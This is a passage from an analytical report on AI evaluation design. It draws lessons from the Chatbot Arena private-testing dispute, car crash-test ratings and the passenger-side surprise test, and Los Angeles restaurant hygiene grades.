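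The dispute over Chatbot Arena was about private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, several of them at the AI company Cohere, found that some large developers could test many unreleased models on the site and publish only the best result. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good models were each scored privately with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. More data helps a developer learn what voters ask and like.

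The Arena team disputed some of the study's figures. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing and that it publishes scores only for models the public can use. If the published score comes only from votes cast after release, the 20 points gained by luck should disappear. But a developer that has tried 27 versions will still have learned much more about the voters than one that has tried only one. Truong and colleagues treat this kind of selective reporting as a threat to the ranking even though the ranking's methods are open.

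The Arena team had already tightened its rules that April, after Meta reached second place with an unreleased version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. According to press reports, the team also told the study's researchers that it would change how it chooses which models to show visitors. But the Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a new reason to please them. A tester could address most of the original complaint by publishing how many versions each developer tried, even if it kept their scores private.

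MLCommons has potential conflicts of its own. It depends partly on sponsors, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their models included in the first results. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, from MLCommons, lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have taken part in its working group. One of the three chairs named in the 2025 paper worked at Google. Developers' staff bring expertise that MLCommons would struggle to find elsewhere, and nothing in the published grades suggests that it favoured them. But outsiders can't check who has seen the official prompts. An auditor not paid by any developer could inspect the access records and report who has seen the prompts without revealing them.

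## Did published crash-test ratings make cars safer?

Frazier modelled the proposed AI consortium on American crash tests, whose results have been public since the late 1970s. Cars have become much safer since then, but laws, seat-belt habits and technology have also changed, so the improvement can't all be due to the ratings. The tests are also useful evidence about openness, because testers tell carmakers in advance exactly how they will crash the cars.

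### How the two American programmes work

A 1972 law required the US government to tell car buyers how well different models protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, ran the first tests of its New Car Assessment Program in 1978. The agency crashed each car head-on into a solid wall at 35 mph, with belted dummies in the front seats, and published the results without passing or failing any car. The legal safety test at the time was at 30 mph. According to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the extra 5 mph adds 36% to the energy of the crash, which makes differences between cars easier to see.

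At first, NHTSA published the injury readings from crash-test dummies as numbers. Congressional committees asked for something easier to understand, and the agency switched to a scale of one to five stars, based on the estimated chance of a serious injury. NHTSA buys the test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't send in a specially strengthened one.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published its own ratings since 1995. It crashes cars in several ways and rates each result good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Models that do well across its tests earn a Top Safety Pick award or the stricter Top Safety Pick+, and carmakers use both in their advertising.

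The institute publishes nearly all of its methods. IIHS's *Passenger vehicle test protocols and technical information* includes the test procedures, the scoring rules, drawings of a barrier and calculators for computing ratings. A carmaker's engineers can build the same barrier, crash their own prototypes and predict the rating before the institute tests the car. An AI developer with equivalent access would have the test items, the evaluation design and a copy of the grader.

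Publishing the test is less risky for cars than for AI models, because a car can't memorise the answers. Engineers usually have to improve the structure, belts or airbags to protect a dummy better, and those improvements also protect a person in a similar crash. But a published test gives engineers little reason to improve protection in other kinds of crash.

### How carmakers responded to a new test

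By 2012, almost every new car earned a good rating in the institute's main frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. The institute found that many of the remaining serious frontal crashes involved only the outer corner of the car, such as when it clips a tree. So it introduced the small overlap test, in which the outer 25% of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The impact largely misses the structure that normally absorbs the energy of a crash.

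The first 11 models tested were all luxury or near-luxury cars, and only three earned a good or acceptable rating (Claims Journal, 2012). Four were rated poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and Audi A4. By June 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

This was fast for the car industry, which redesigns a typical model only about every five years. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) found that 14% of newly redesigned models gained an IIHS award they had not held the year before, compared with 3% of other models. An IIHS spokesman quoted in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection* (Mays) said some carmakers had taken a "Band-Aid approach", reinforcing only the driver's side because that was quicker when a full redesign was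 years away.

### The surprise test

Engineers at the institute had noticed that some cars had extra structure on the driver's side only. They took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger's side, which no published rating had covered.

| Model | Provisional passenger-side rating | Intrusion into the cabin, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
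| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually the same |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door came open, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off.

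Only one of the seven did as well on the passenger's side, but that count slightly overstates the neglect. The Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, but it lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags. The differences between sides in the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be chance. The other four had clearly weaker passenger sides. Two of them, the Forester and the CX-5, looked symmetrical even after engineers had removed the bumper covers, so an inspector could not have seen the difference.

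The surprise worked as a held-out test because both front corners of a car face the same kind of crash, but only one had counted toward a rating. A carmaker trying to protect everyone in the front seats would have strengthened both. The gap between the two results shows roughly how much of the improvement was specific to the test, though the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may also brace the driver's side. MLCommons can make a similar comparison between a model's scores on its practice and official prompts.

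The institute also crashed the CR-V and the RAV4 on the passenger's side in the older test, with 40% overlap, and both did well. Testers in countries that drive on the left run a similar test on the right side of the car, so a company selling worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. Nobody else was running the small overlap test. The institute normally ran it on only one side, and the RAV4 was strong in that test only on that side.

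Carmakers weren't cheating when they reinforced the driver's side first. The institute had encouraged them to do so if it let them improve more vehicles quickly, and every car has a driver. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and buyers had no easy way to learn which cars protected passengers. Before the 2016 results, Cars.com asked every major carmaker whether it had reinforced only one side. Mays reports that Honda said it protected both sides equally, and the CR-V's results for the two sides were nearly equal. Toyota called the information proprietary, and Nissan did not reply.

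### After the surprise

A new test can surprise manufacturers only once. In October 2017 the institute began publishing passenger-side ratings, and Autoblog (2017) reported that cars would need a good or acceptable one to win Top Safety Pick+. The 2016 results had given manufacturers reason to expect a new test, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating. "Clearly, some manufacturers were paying attention," an institute engineer said in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017).

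These were newer cars of a different type, so the comparison with the seven SUVs is rough. For a closer comparison, Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test* reports that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating in a later round. By 2023, virtually every vehicle the institute tested did well on both sides. Published passenger-side ratings had given carmakers another target, and the institute accepted carmakers' own video and data for these ratings, with occasional audits (IIHS, 2017).

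The institute could have made carmakers strengthen both sides more cheaply by randomly choosing which side to test, as it usually did in its roof-strength test from 2009 to 2022. Lazear's reasoning about speeding drivers explains why this can work. Suppose a bad rating costs a carmaker 4 units and strengthening the second side costs 1. A carmaker that strengthens only one side has an even chance of a bad rating, so it saves 1 unit but loses 2 on average, and it would do better to strengthen both. If strengthening the second side cost 3 units, the carmaker would do better to strengthen only one.

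Under IIHS's *Roof Strength Test Protocol* (2022), if a roof looks asymmetrical, engineers test the side they expect to be weaker. This makes it riskier for a carmaker to make one side weaker, but it could still get away with a hidden difference like the Forester's half the time. NHTSA's *Roof Crush Resistance* standard (2009), a federal rule, avoids the problem by requiring the same vehicle to pass on one side and then the other.

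### What buyers do with the ratings

Carmakers have more reason to seek good safety ratings when buyers respond to them. In telephone surveys, nearly half of American Volvo dealers reported more interest in the S60 after it earned one of the first good small overlap ratings in 2012. They reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. The following year, the Forester was the only small SUV in its group to earn a good rating, and Subaru dealers reported a 14% rise in its sales. Three years later, the surprise test showed that the 2014 Forester protected passengers much less well than drivers.

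The surveys cover only about a week on each side of an announcement, and they rely on what dealers chose to report. Duong and Scott's *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (2025) has better evidence, from new-car registrations in Texas between 2014 and 2019. The institute changes its award requirements most years, so a car can gain or lose an award because the rules have changed. Duong and Scott compared models with the same individual test results but a different award status, and found that an award raised demand by about 11%. Part of this increase probably comes from the advertising that follows an award.

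Buyers seem to pay attention mainly to the award. Liu and colleagues found no sign that buyers combined the ratings from separate tests, although those ratings were public. A carmaker therefore gains most from improvements that help it win the award.

### Whether better-rated cars prevent deaths

A carmaker could earn a good rating by designing for the test without making the car much safer on the road, so researchers have compared ratings with deaths in real crashes. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, Kahane (1994) studied 396 head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and both cars were like those NHTSA had tested. Because the two cars are in the same collision, differences in mileage and road conditions matter much less. Lie and Tingvall (2002) made a similar comparison using Europe's star ratings and car-to-car crashes.

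The IIHS has studied its own ratings. *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (Teoh and Lund) compared drivers hit on the left side. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) looked at frontal crashes. Both studies adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

| Study | Comparison | Reduction in risk |
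|---|---|---|
| Kahane | Good and poor scores in NHTSA's frontal test, cars of equal weight | 15–25% (driver deaths) |
| Lie and Tingvall | Three or four European stars, against two or no rating | About 30% (severe or fatal injuries) |
| Teoh and Lund | Good and poor in the IIHS side test | 70% (driver deaths) |
| Teoh and Monfort | Good and poor in the IIHS small overlap test | 12% (driver deaths) |

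The last two figures differ so much partly because they cover different kinds of crashes. Teoh and Lund counted crashes that were fairly similar to the side test. Crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every frontal crash, even those in which the new structure made little difference.

The ratings between good and poor are less reliable. In the small overlap study, cars rated acceptable had an 11% lower risk than cars rated poor, almost the same reduction as for cars rated good, and the 5% reduction for cars rated marginal could have been due to chance. Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), an earlier study of the institute's frontal ratings, found that better-rated cars generally had fewer driver deaths, but not in every group of vehicles.

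The main difficulty with this evidence is that careful drivers may be more likely to choose well-rated cars. People who drive slowly, keep their distance and avoid driving after drinking would die less often in any car. The IIHS studies count deaths per crash, which accounts for careful drivers having fewer crashes, but those drivers may also crash at lower speeds. Liu and colleagues say differences between drivers can distort the result even in head-on collisions.

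Liu and colleagues used the cut-offs in the ratings to separate the effect of the driver from the effect of the car. If one car just earns an award and another just misses it, their structures should be about equally protective. Buyers see only the award, so if the first car's drivers die less often, the likely reason is that more careful people bought it. Using this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die.

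This is a large effect. Without any correction, the driver death rate was about 21% lower in award-winning models than in the others. The two percentages come from different calculations, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but a simple comparison of death rates may reflect who buys the cars as much as the cars themselves. The bias can also run the other way. In Duong and Scott's Texas data, award winners looked safer after a correction for who drove them than before it.

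After the correction, the test measurements still predicted deaths in Liu and colleagues' data, and predicted them more strongly than the award did. The crash tests therefore seem to measure something real about a car's safety, although the award is a poor summary of the results.

### What stars and awards leave out

NHTSA's star ratings became less useful because nearly every car scored well. In 2004 the average frontal rating for drivers was 4.6 out of five stars, and more than 95% of that year's crash tests earned four or five. This was partly a success, because cars had improved, but GAO concluded that the programme now gave carmakers little incentive to improve safety further and showed buyers few differences between cars.

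A vehicle could also earn a high rating despite a serious weakness. The IIHS had rated 27 vehicles poor in its side test, mostly because they had no side airbags, but NHTSA gave 21 of them four or five stars. NHTSA's moving barrier was about the height of a compact car, while the IIHS barrier resembled an SUV, and NHTSA left head injuries out of its side ratings.

NHTSA was slow to fix such problems. It normally invited public comment before changing the programme, and it preferred to change the legal standards first, whereas the institute could change a test by internal decision. By 2005, NHTSA was raising the legal frontal test to 35 mph, which would leave the rating test no harder than the legal minimum. It tightened its ratings in 2011, but Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that most vehicles still earned four or five stars. NHTSA also published its results late. When its 2004 buyers'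 brochure came out, Americans had already bought about 46% of that year's new cars and trucks. A similar delay would be worse for AI models, which developers may replace within months.

Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if buyers saw a safety score on a continuous scale instead of an IIHS award. They used crash measurements and vehicle dimensions to estimate an average driver's risk of dying in each model, then used US sales between 2013 and 2017 to estimate how much buyers valued the award. In the simulation, some award winners lost up to half their sales, and some safer models without an award gained as much.

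In the simulation, driver deaths fell by 7.4% when car designs and prices stayed the same. Roughly 25,000 people die in vehicles in the US each year, so a reduction of that size would save about 1,850 lives a year, but only after people had replaced their existing cars. When prices could change, deaths fell by only 5.2%, because makers of the less safe cars cut their prices and kept some of their customers.

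The institute's award requires a car to clear every threshold, so a car that does very well on most measures can miss out while a mediocre one that just clears them all wins. Liu and colleagues tried giving awards to the same share of vehicles, but choosing those with the lowest estimated risk of death. This change alone reduced deaths by 3.8%, about half as much as a precise score would.

The simulation assumes buyers would respond to the number as readily as they now respond to an award, which may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a simple certificate led people to ignore more precise information beside it.

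### How thresholds change effort

A coarse rating also affects how hard producers try. Suppose cars can score up to 100, and three carmakers would aim for 90, 76 and 55 if the scores were public. If the rater instead publishes only whether each car reaches 80, the second carmaker has a reason to gain four points. The first can save money by dropping to 80, because buyers won't see the other ten points. The third may decide that 80 is out of reach and do no more than the law requires.

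Whether the threshold makes cars safer overall depends on how many carmakers are in each position. Adding more grades gives the first and third groups a reason to improve, but it weakens the second group's incentive because those carmakers now lose less by staying in a lower grade.

Carmakers seem to aim for the rating cut-offs. Liu and colleagues found that two measurements from the institute's side test, rib compression and how far the pillar between the doors moved inward, clustered just on the better side of the cut-offs. By 2015 the clustering was strongest at the cut-off for the top grade.

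A rater would find it hard to set the best threshold even if it wanted to, because a standard that is worth meeting for one car model may be too expensive for another. Liu and colleagues estimated the extra profit a model would earn in its first two years of sales from being known as safe. The median was $48 million, but the middle half of the models ranged from $17 million to $128 million.

They could not predict how carmakers would redesign their cars if a precise score replaced the award, so they calculated how bad the response would have to be to cancel the benefit to buyers. Award winners would have to give up almost a quarter of their safety advantage over other cars. That seems unlikely, especially because the safest carmakers would get credit for exceeding the award's threshold.

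Finer scores would also be informative. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*, a study of driver deaths, found that better test measurements were associated with fewer deaths, even on measures where at least three quarters of vehicles were already in the good range.

### Why a rating might ignore a car's size

More accurate information can also do harm. A frontal crash into a fixed barrier is like a collision with a car of the same weight, so the ratings don't measure the advantage of being in the heavier vehicle. Ratings that did could encourage people to buy heavier cars, which protect their own occupants but endanger the people in the other car. Duong and Scott estimate that when the opposing vehicle is 1,000 pounds heavier, the risk of death rises by about 31% of its average level.

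Duong and Scott calculated that if the ratings gave credit for weight, heavier cars would earn better ratings and sell better. That would make the roads more dangerous for everyone in a lighter car and give the next buyers a reason to choose something heavier still. For every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier. They estimated the immediate cost to other people at about $213 million a year in deaths.

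These figures depend on several assumptions, including how quickly people replace their cars, but the argument is sound. A rating that reports only the buyer's own risk can encourage choices that endanger others. Existing crash tests may have done this to some extent. Some experts told GAO that carmakers had made large vehicles stiffer to score well, and that stiffness can make them more dangerous to smaller vehicles. An AI rating that measured only how well a model served its user would have a similar fault.

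### Ratings, laws and new technology

Between 1993 and 2003, American road deaths fell from 1.75 to 1.48 per 100 million miles travelled. The Department of Transportation credited several things, including greater seat-belt use, less drunk driving, legal safety standards and the rating programme. The trend alone therefore can't show how much the ratings contributed.

It is hard to tell how much ratings contributed to the spread of side airbags. The institute designed its 2003 side test partly to encourage them, and no car earned a good rating without airbags that protected the head. But carmakers had also promised to install them, and federal side-impact rules were on the way. Teoh and Lund avoided part of this problem by studying only vehicles with standard head and torso airbags, so the presence of airbags can't explain the 70% difference in risk. The strength of the car's structure predicted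 deaths best. The test therefore measured more than whether a car had airbags, but the study doesn't show that the rating caused carmakers to build stronger cars.

The small overlap test is much better evidence that ratings change cars. In 2016 the IIHS said it was the only organisation running the test, and the improvements came soon after testing began. Some carmakers reinforced only the side the institute struck. If the cause had been better steel or a general concern for safety, they would probably have strengthened both sides, so the one-sided fixes are the clearest sign that the rating caused the change.

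We can roughly estimate how much this one test might have achieved. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about 10% of vehicles were rated good when the test began and 40% were rated poor. If the rest were evenly split between acceptable and marginal, Teoh and Monfort's figures imply that moving every vehicle to good would reduce driver deaths in frontal crashes by about 7%. Frontal crashes caused about 41% of deaths in passenger vehicles in 2003, so this might be 3% of all deaths in those vehicles if passengers benefited as much as drivers. The true figure would be lower if good cars have fewer deaths partly because their drivers are more careful.

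## Did restaurant hygiene grades make food safer?

Los Angeles County began putting hygiene grades in restaurant windows in 1998. Two economists found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%, and for years this was the best-known evidence that a simple published rating could protect people from harm. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 places around the world later adopted grades, and that people cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates the researchers found. Better data have since undermined the finding that grades reduced illness, but there is still good evidence that diners paid attention to them.

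### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a card with their latest inspection result, and the rule took effect on January 16, 1998. Inspectors started each restaurant at 100 points and took off a set number for each fault, such as five for food at the wrong temperature. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the score instead of a letter.

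Each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to adopt the rule. Every restaurant got a card at its next inspection, but owners in cities that had not adopted the rule could choose not to display the card. By the end of 1998, about 80% of restaurants were in places that required display.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with individual restaurants' quarterly revenue, taken from confidential tax data, and hospital admissions for digestive illness throughout California from 1995 to 1999.

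Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to 90 over the period, but most of that rise came from changes in how inspectors scored restaurants. In July 1997, they stopped scoring on overall impression, which added about 8 points, and another change in March 1998 added about 2. Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to the mandatory display of grade cards. Where display was voluntary, the cards raised scores by 3.9%.

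Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The average restaurant in the sample took in about $260,000 a year, so an A instead of a B was worth about $13,000 a year.

Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and voluntary ones by 13%. Diners could have caused some of this fall by switching to cleaner restaurants. Jin and Leslie used the revenue data to account for this, and concluded that restaurants must also have become cleaner.

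Jin and Leslie warned against treating the small difference between compulsory and voluntary display as evidence for unravelling, the theory that producers reveal their quality without being forced to. They noted that owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for display to become compulsory. Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants in Maricopa County, where posting stayed voluntary, agreed to it in only 58% of inspections.

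### The salmonella outbreak

Illness rises and falls for many reasons, so a fall in Los Angeles alone would be weak evidence that the cards worked. Jin and Leslie made their estimate using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison area from the change in the area with the new policy. If admissions fell by 20% in Los Angeles and 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the cards would be a reduction of 15 percentage points. That estimate is correct only if admissions in both areas would have changed by the same percentage without the cards.

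Jin and Leslie found that in 1998, hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders that restaurant hygiene should not affect, such as ulcers, did not fall in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues re-examined the finding while planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle. Using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, peaking in about 1994. Northern California largely escaped. The main cause seems to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing and vaccination. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995, so they showed illness falling in Los Angeles but not the outbreak that had raised it.

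Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades but a very similar outbreak. The table gives reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| County | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by 3.9 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and by 8.3 in Orange County. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two counties would imply that the grades made an extra 4.4 people per 100,000 ill. One pair of counties in one year is far too little data to support that conclusion, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the choice of comparison.

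Ho and colleagues also ran placebo tests, repeating Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced cards in 1998. San Diego and Riverside had been grading restaurants for decades, but none of those counties had changed its policy, so the analysis should have found no effect. Instead, it estimated that the imaginary cards reduced admissions by 24% to 27%, the same range that Ho and colleagues got for the real cards in Los Angeles.

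The original model was also flawed because it lacked an interaction term. It let foodborne illness and other digestive disorders follow separate trends in Los Angeles, but made them share one trend in the comparison area. The next table shows why this matters when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. The figures are changes in the logarithm of admissions after 1998, multiplied by 100, so they are approximately percentage changes.

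| Area | Foodborne illness | Other digestive disorders |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −19 | +8 |
| Rest of Southern California, actual change | −19 | +9 |
| Rest of Southern California, with one shared trend | −5 | −5 |

With the actual changes, the effect of the cards is (−19 + 19) − (8 − 9), or +1, which is practically nothing. With the shared trend, it is (−19 + 5) − (8 + 5), or −27, which looks like a fall of about a quarter.

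Ho and colleagues added the missing term but kept all of California as the comparison, including the north, which had no outbreak. Compulsory cards still seemed to reduce admissions by about 18%. When they counted campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original analysis had left out, the estimate dropped to about 10% and could have been due to chance.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and they offer no evidence against them.

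### Jin and Leslie's reply

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties too, for example if a restaurant chain tightened its rules in all its kitchens. According to Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Jin and Leslie also accepted that results with the interaction term were more trustworthy.

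Handan-Nader and Ho thought it much more likely that the outbreak explained the pattern. San Diego is far enough from Los Angeles that few people would regularly eat in both. If better hygiene had spread outward from Los Angeles, illness should have fallen there first and most. Instead, the apparent effect was just as large in the rest of Southern California and had already appeared in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's count, the average Los Angeles restaurant had no grade card for about 85% of that quarter, because inspectors were still working through the county. Some Los Angeles owners may have cleaned up before their first graded inspection, but it is hard to see why owners in other counties would have done so just as quickly.

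Handan-Nader and Ho also added hospital data from 1993 and 1994. Between those years, foodborne admissions in Los Angeles rose by more than a quarter relative to northern California. They stayed high until 1997, then returned to roughly their 1993 level in 1998. That sudden drop made the cards look very effective, but the end of an outbreak would have produced the same drop.

The outbreak is the better explanation, which leaves no good evidence that the cards in Los Angeles reduced illness. They may still have had some effect. In the corrected comparison with Southern California, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero, but the margin of error was about 20% in either direction, so the study would probably have missed a reduction of one admission in ten.

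Los Angeles County also had only 300 to 450 such admissions a year, so a 20% fall would mean at most about 90 fewer. A single salmonella outbreak linked to one poultry company put about 186 Californians in hospital in 2014.

### A randomised trial in Seattle

Ho and colleagues ran their planned trial in King County, which includes Seattle and introduced restaurant ratings in 2017. The county wanted every restaurant to have a rating, so the researchers could not leave any out. They divided the county into four regions and randomized the order in which the regions started. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) found that the ratings had no appreciable effect on foodborne illness or hospital admissions.

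They also sent a separate team, trained by the US Food and Drug Administration, to observe restaurants over 18 months without grading them. The team saw no appreciable change in how staff handled food. Official inspectors may have become less likely to record serious violations even where practices had not changed, so the official records alone could have made the ratings look like a success.

Hygiene grades may have led more people to report suspected food poisoning, which could help officials find outbreaks sooner. The researchers are unsure whether this effect lasted.

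The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, so it would probably have found an effect as large as the one first reported for Los Angeles, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. It also could not measure benefits that took years to appear, because once every region had ratings, no unrated regions were left for comparison.

### How grading changed the inspectors

Jin and Leslie had already noticed that the Los Angeles scores formed a smooth curve before the cards, but afterward had a sharp spike at 90, the lowest score that earned an A. They suspected that inspectors were overlooking a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short. Few inspectors would want to cost an owner $13,000 a year over one point. Some restaurants may have aimed for exactly 90, since diners could not tell a 90 from a 99, but Jin and Leslie thought this much less plausible.

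Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that this kind of leniency could make grades almost useless. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so diners could learn very little from the card. Federal star ratings were similarly unhelpful to car buyers when almost every car earned four or five stars.

New York began grading restaurants in July 2010. Grades varied between restaurants, but inspections were so inconsistent that a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Ho and colleagues report that the city set aside $3.2 million to introduce grading, which increased the food-safety programme's budget by about 19%. The city then had to divert inspectors from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades.

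Ho recommends in *Fudging the Nudge* that health departments simplify their inspection criteria so that inspectors' scores differ less. Before it introduced its ratings, King County instead sent randomly chosen pairs of inspectors to the same restaurants, had them score each one separately, and used the results to write training materials. A randomised test in 2016 showed that this made inspections more accurate and consistent.

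AI raters would be less likely than restaurant inspectors to feel sorry for those they grade, and automatic grading removes sympathy from the scoring. But people still have to write the scoring rules and hear appeals, and a developer that narrowly misses a top grade can afford to argue for much longer than a restaurant can. A rater could reduce the pressure by publishing the score beside the grade, because customers who see the scores will not think much worse of an 89 than of a 90.

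### Whether diners used the grades

In a survey cited by CityHealth, which promotes restaurant grading, 81% of adult New Yorkers had seen a grade in a restaurant window, and 88% of those had considered it when deciding where to eat. People may overstate their attention to grades in surveys, so sales are better evidence.

*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?*, an evaluation of the New York scheme, found that restaurants complied better with food-safety rules but had no clear increase in sales just after grading began. Silver, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, found that restaurants with an A earned more than those with a B, and those with a C earned less. Both results can be true if the grades moved diners between restaurants without making them eat out more often, which would still give a restaurant a reason to want an A.

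Dai and Luca worked with San Francisco and the review website Yelp to test how diners respond to hygiene scores online (*Digitizing Disclosure*, 2020). When Yelp added the scores to restaurants' pages, "purchase intentions" for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, according to an earlier summary by Dai and Luca. The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA* explains that purchase intentions are steps such as looking up directions or calling the restaurant. These steps don't show how many people ate there, but people who don't look up a restaurant are probably less likely to eat there.

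Yelp then added an alert that appeared only for restaurants with poor scores. Marketing Dive reports that the alert reduced purchase intentions by a further 7%. Since the scores were already on the site, diners must have been responding to how prominent the warning was.

When Yelp extended the alerts to Chicago, it limited them to the worst 1% of restaurants, or about 30. A warning like this gives most restaurants no reason to improve, but also nothing to dispute. An AI rater that could not reliably rank the leading models might still be able to warn customers about the worst models.

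### From a grade to less illness

A hygiene grade prevents illness only if it measures something that matters, diners act on it, restaurants respond by becoming cleaner, and the cleaning removes whatever makes people ill. Diners in Los Angeles and San Francisco seem to have acted on the information, but the evidence for the other three conditions is weaker.

Evidence is mixed on whether restaurants with bad inspection scores cause more outbreaks, according to *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, an account of the King County project. One reason may be that a score combines serious faults with minor ones. In Los Angeles, a restaurant lost two points for a dirty but working toilet and only three for signs of cockroaches.

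An inspector also learns little about the rest of the year from a single visit. King County therefore based its ratings on serious violations over the last four inspections. If the errors in those inspections are independent, averaging the four results halves the typical error. An AI rater can repeat a test much more cheaply than a health department can repeat an inspection.

Higher scores can come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Jin and Leslie tried to separate the two by looking at faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or damaged walls. An inspector can't easily ignore these, because the next inspector may ask why nobody recorded them. Such violations fell by about 19% after grade cards were introduced, so some restaurants probably did make improvements. But repairing a wall does little to prevent unsafe cooking, such as serving undercooked chicken.

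*Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, a study of New York restaurants, suggests that owners work hardest on what customers notice. Yelp reviews were most informative about pests and food temperature, and restaurants with more exposure to Yelp seemed to do better on both. An AI developer under pressure from customers might similarly fix the failures that users see and neglect those that harm other people.

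Officials can rarely tell which restaurant made someone ill. King County received 3,280 complaints about food poisoning between 2011 and 2016, and laboratory tests confirmed a link to a restaurant in only 21 cases. So researchers must compare illness across whole cities or regions, where one bad batch of eggs can hide a policy's real effect or create a false one.

In New York, Ho found no discernible fall in illness after grading began. Firestone and Hedberg reported in 2018 that salmonella infections had fallen faster in the city than in the rest of the state, but a similar comparison had produced a wrong result in Los Angeles.

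A worthwhile benefit could also be too small to detect. Suppose restaurants cause half of all food poisoning and grades prevent a tenth of those cases. Total illness would fall by 5%, and the King County trial would almost certainly have missed it. Yet Americans suffer about 46 million foodborne illnesses a year, so a 5% reduction nationwide would prevent 2.3 million.

Harm from AI may be even harder to trace to a particular model, so it would help to plan the measurement before any ratings begin, as King County did. A rater could not easily introduce AI ratings one region at a time, but it could first publish grades for a few randomly chosen kinds of harm and see whether models improved faster on those than on the rest. It would need private tests of both the graded and ungraded harms that did not count toward any grade, much as the separate team in King County observed restaurants without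 rating them.

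## What other disclosure rules did to producers' safety efforts

Diners can avoid a restaurant with a bad grade, but many disclosure rules cover things that people can't easily shop for, such as tap water or the safety of a mine. Studies of several of these rules found very different results. American workplaces, mines and water suppliers had fewer recorded safety violations after their records became more prominent. Hospitals in two states, however, responded to published death rates by operating on healthier patients, and many nursing homes leave serious injuries out of the data behind their star ratings.

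### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

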